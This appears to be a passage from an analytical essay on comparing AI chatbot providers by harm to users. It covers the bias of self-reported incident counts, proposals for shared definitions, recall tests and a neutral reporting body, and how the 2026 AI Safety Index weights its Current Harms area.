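Suppose Alder learns from its records that most injuries follow overnight sessions, and introduces a safeguard that halves the total number of injuries. The next year it has 50 injuries, and finds and publishes 30 of them. Alder still looks six times as dangerous as Birch, although Birch now harms twice as many people.

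Whoever compiles the ranking can avoid part of this error, without anyone's cooperation, by comparing only cases that outsiders found. The counts are then five each in the first year, and about two or three against five in the second. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the right direction. Alder's own figure belongs in a separate column, where Birch's entry should be "not measured". According to Mengesha and colleagues, treating missing data as an absence of harm is one of the basic errors in reading incident counts.

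This does not remove the penalty in court or in the news. Ranking providers that publish no figures below those that do could help. But such a rule would measure openness, and a small company with few injuries among its users and no research staff would come last.

### Common definitions, shared tests and a neutral body

Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies develop safeguards largely in isolation because legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. They call for shared standards, clear scoring rules and privacy-protecting ways to report on users.

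Common definitions would stop Alder from counting every psychiatric emergency while another provider counts only deaths, but they would not make Birch look for cases. They could also give companies an incentive to argue over borderline cases, so a definition needs worked examples and someone to settle disputes.

A shared test set would let an outside body compare recall, the share of true cases that each provider flags. If a provider flagged 60% of the true cases in the test, its 30 published injuries would suggest a real total of about 50. This correction would be rough, because the provider may detect real injuries at a different rate than test cases, and many injuries leave no sign in the chat. The outside body would have to keep the test conversations secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their systems to pass.

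Reporting to a neutral body addresses the penalty most directly. If every provider sent its figures to one organisation that published them all on the same day, no company would face the press coverage alone. The body could also follow up every provider's reports in the same way and remove duplicates across companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that systematic incident monitoring has improved safety in aviation, nuclear power and the monitoring of medicines.

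Participation would have to be compulsory, or Birch would stay out. The body would also need funding that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. If it kept everything confidential to encourage candour, the public could compare chatbots no better than before. Publishing totals by provider while withholding individual records seems a reasonable compromise.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempts to rank AI companies overall cover much more than harm to users. The newest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026, though not every expert graded every area. Each area's score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score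 is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

Current Harms, one of the six areas, has nine indicators. Four are groups of standard safety tests, and others cover watermarks, privacy, protection against removing safeguards, and military use. Only one covers safety incidents and the company's response. If the experts had weighted the nine equally, that one would have made up just under 2% of the overall score. It also includes cyberattacks and leaked data, so injuries to users would count for even less.

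The institute lets each expert decide how much each indicator matters, and incidents clearly mattered to some. xAI and Google DeepMind both averaged 0.87 out of 1 on one of the safety tests, but xAI received an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised images of real people, including minors.

The list of incidents does not follow the procedure above. It does not divide by the number of users, so a popular chatbot has more chances to appear. Google's entry includes the lawsuits over Character.AI, a separate company that the index does not grade. Anthropic's entry includes a hacking campaign that the company itself detected and disclosed, a real example of Alder's problem. The index partly makes up for this by giving credit for openness in another area, Information Sharing.

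The table shows how much the order depends on the weight given to Current Harms. The last column is approximate because it uses the published letter grades, which appear to round scores down.

| Company | Published score | Grade for Current Harms | Score if Current Harms counted for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.0 |
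| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 0.9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 1.1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.1 |

Given their letter grades, no choice of weights can reverse the order of the top three, because Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in all six areas and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google's. Weights matter more lower in the ranking. Meta is fourth overall, but Alibaba Cloud would overtake it if Current Harms counted for more than roughly 40% of the score instead of a sixth, and Z.ai would overtake it at a slightly higher weight. Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 apart in the published ranking, so one expert changing one grade by a full letter could swap them. Outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

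Even with stable weights, the index does not rank providers by harm to users. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on tests and documented incidents probably understates present harm, and it names psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths among the harms that standard tests miss. Much of Anthropic's lead comes from its scores for governance and information sharing. These practices may help prevent injuries, but the scores do not measure injuries. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would learn little from the overall grade, and the index leaves out Character.AI and Replika.
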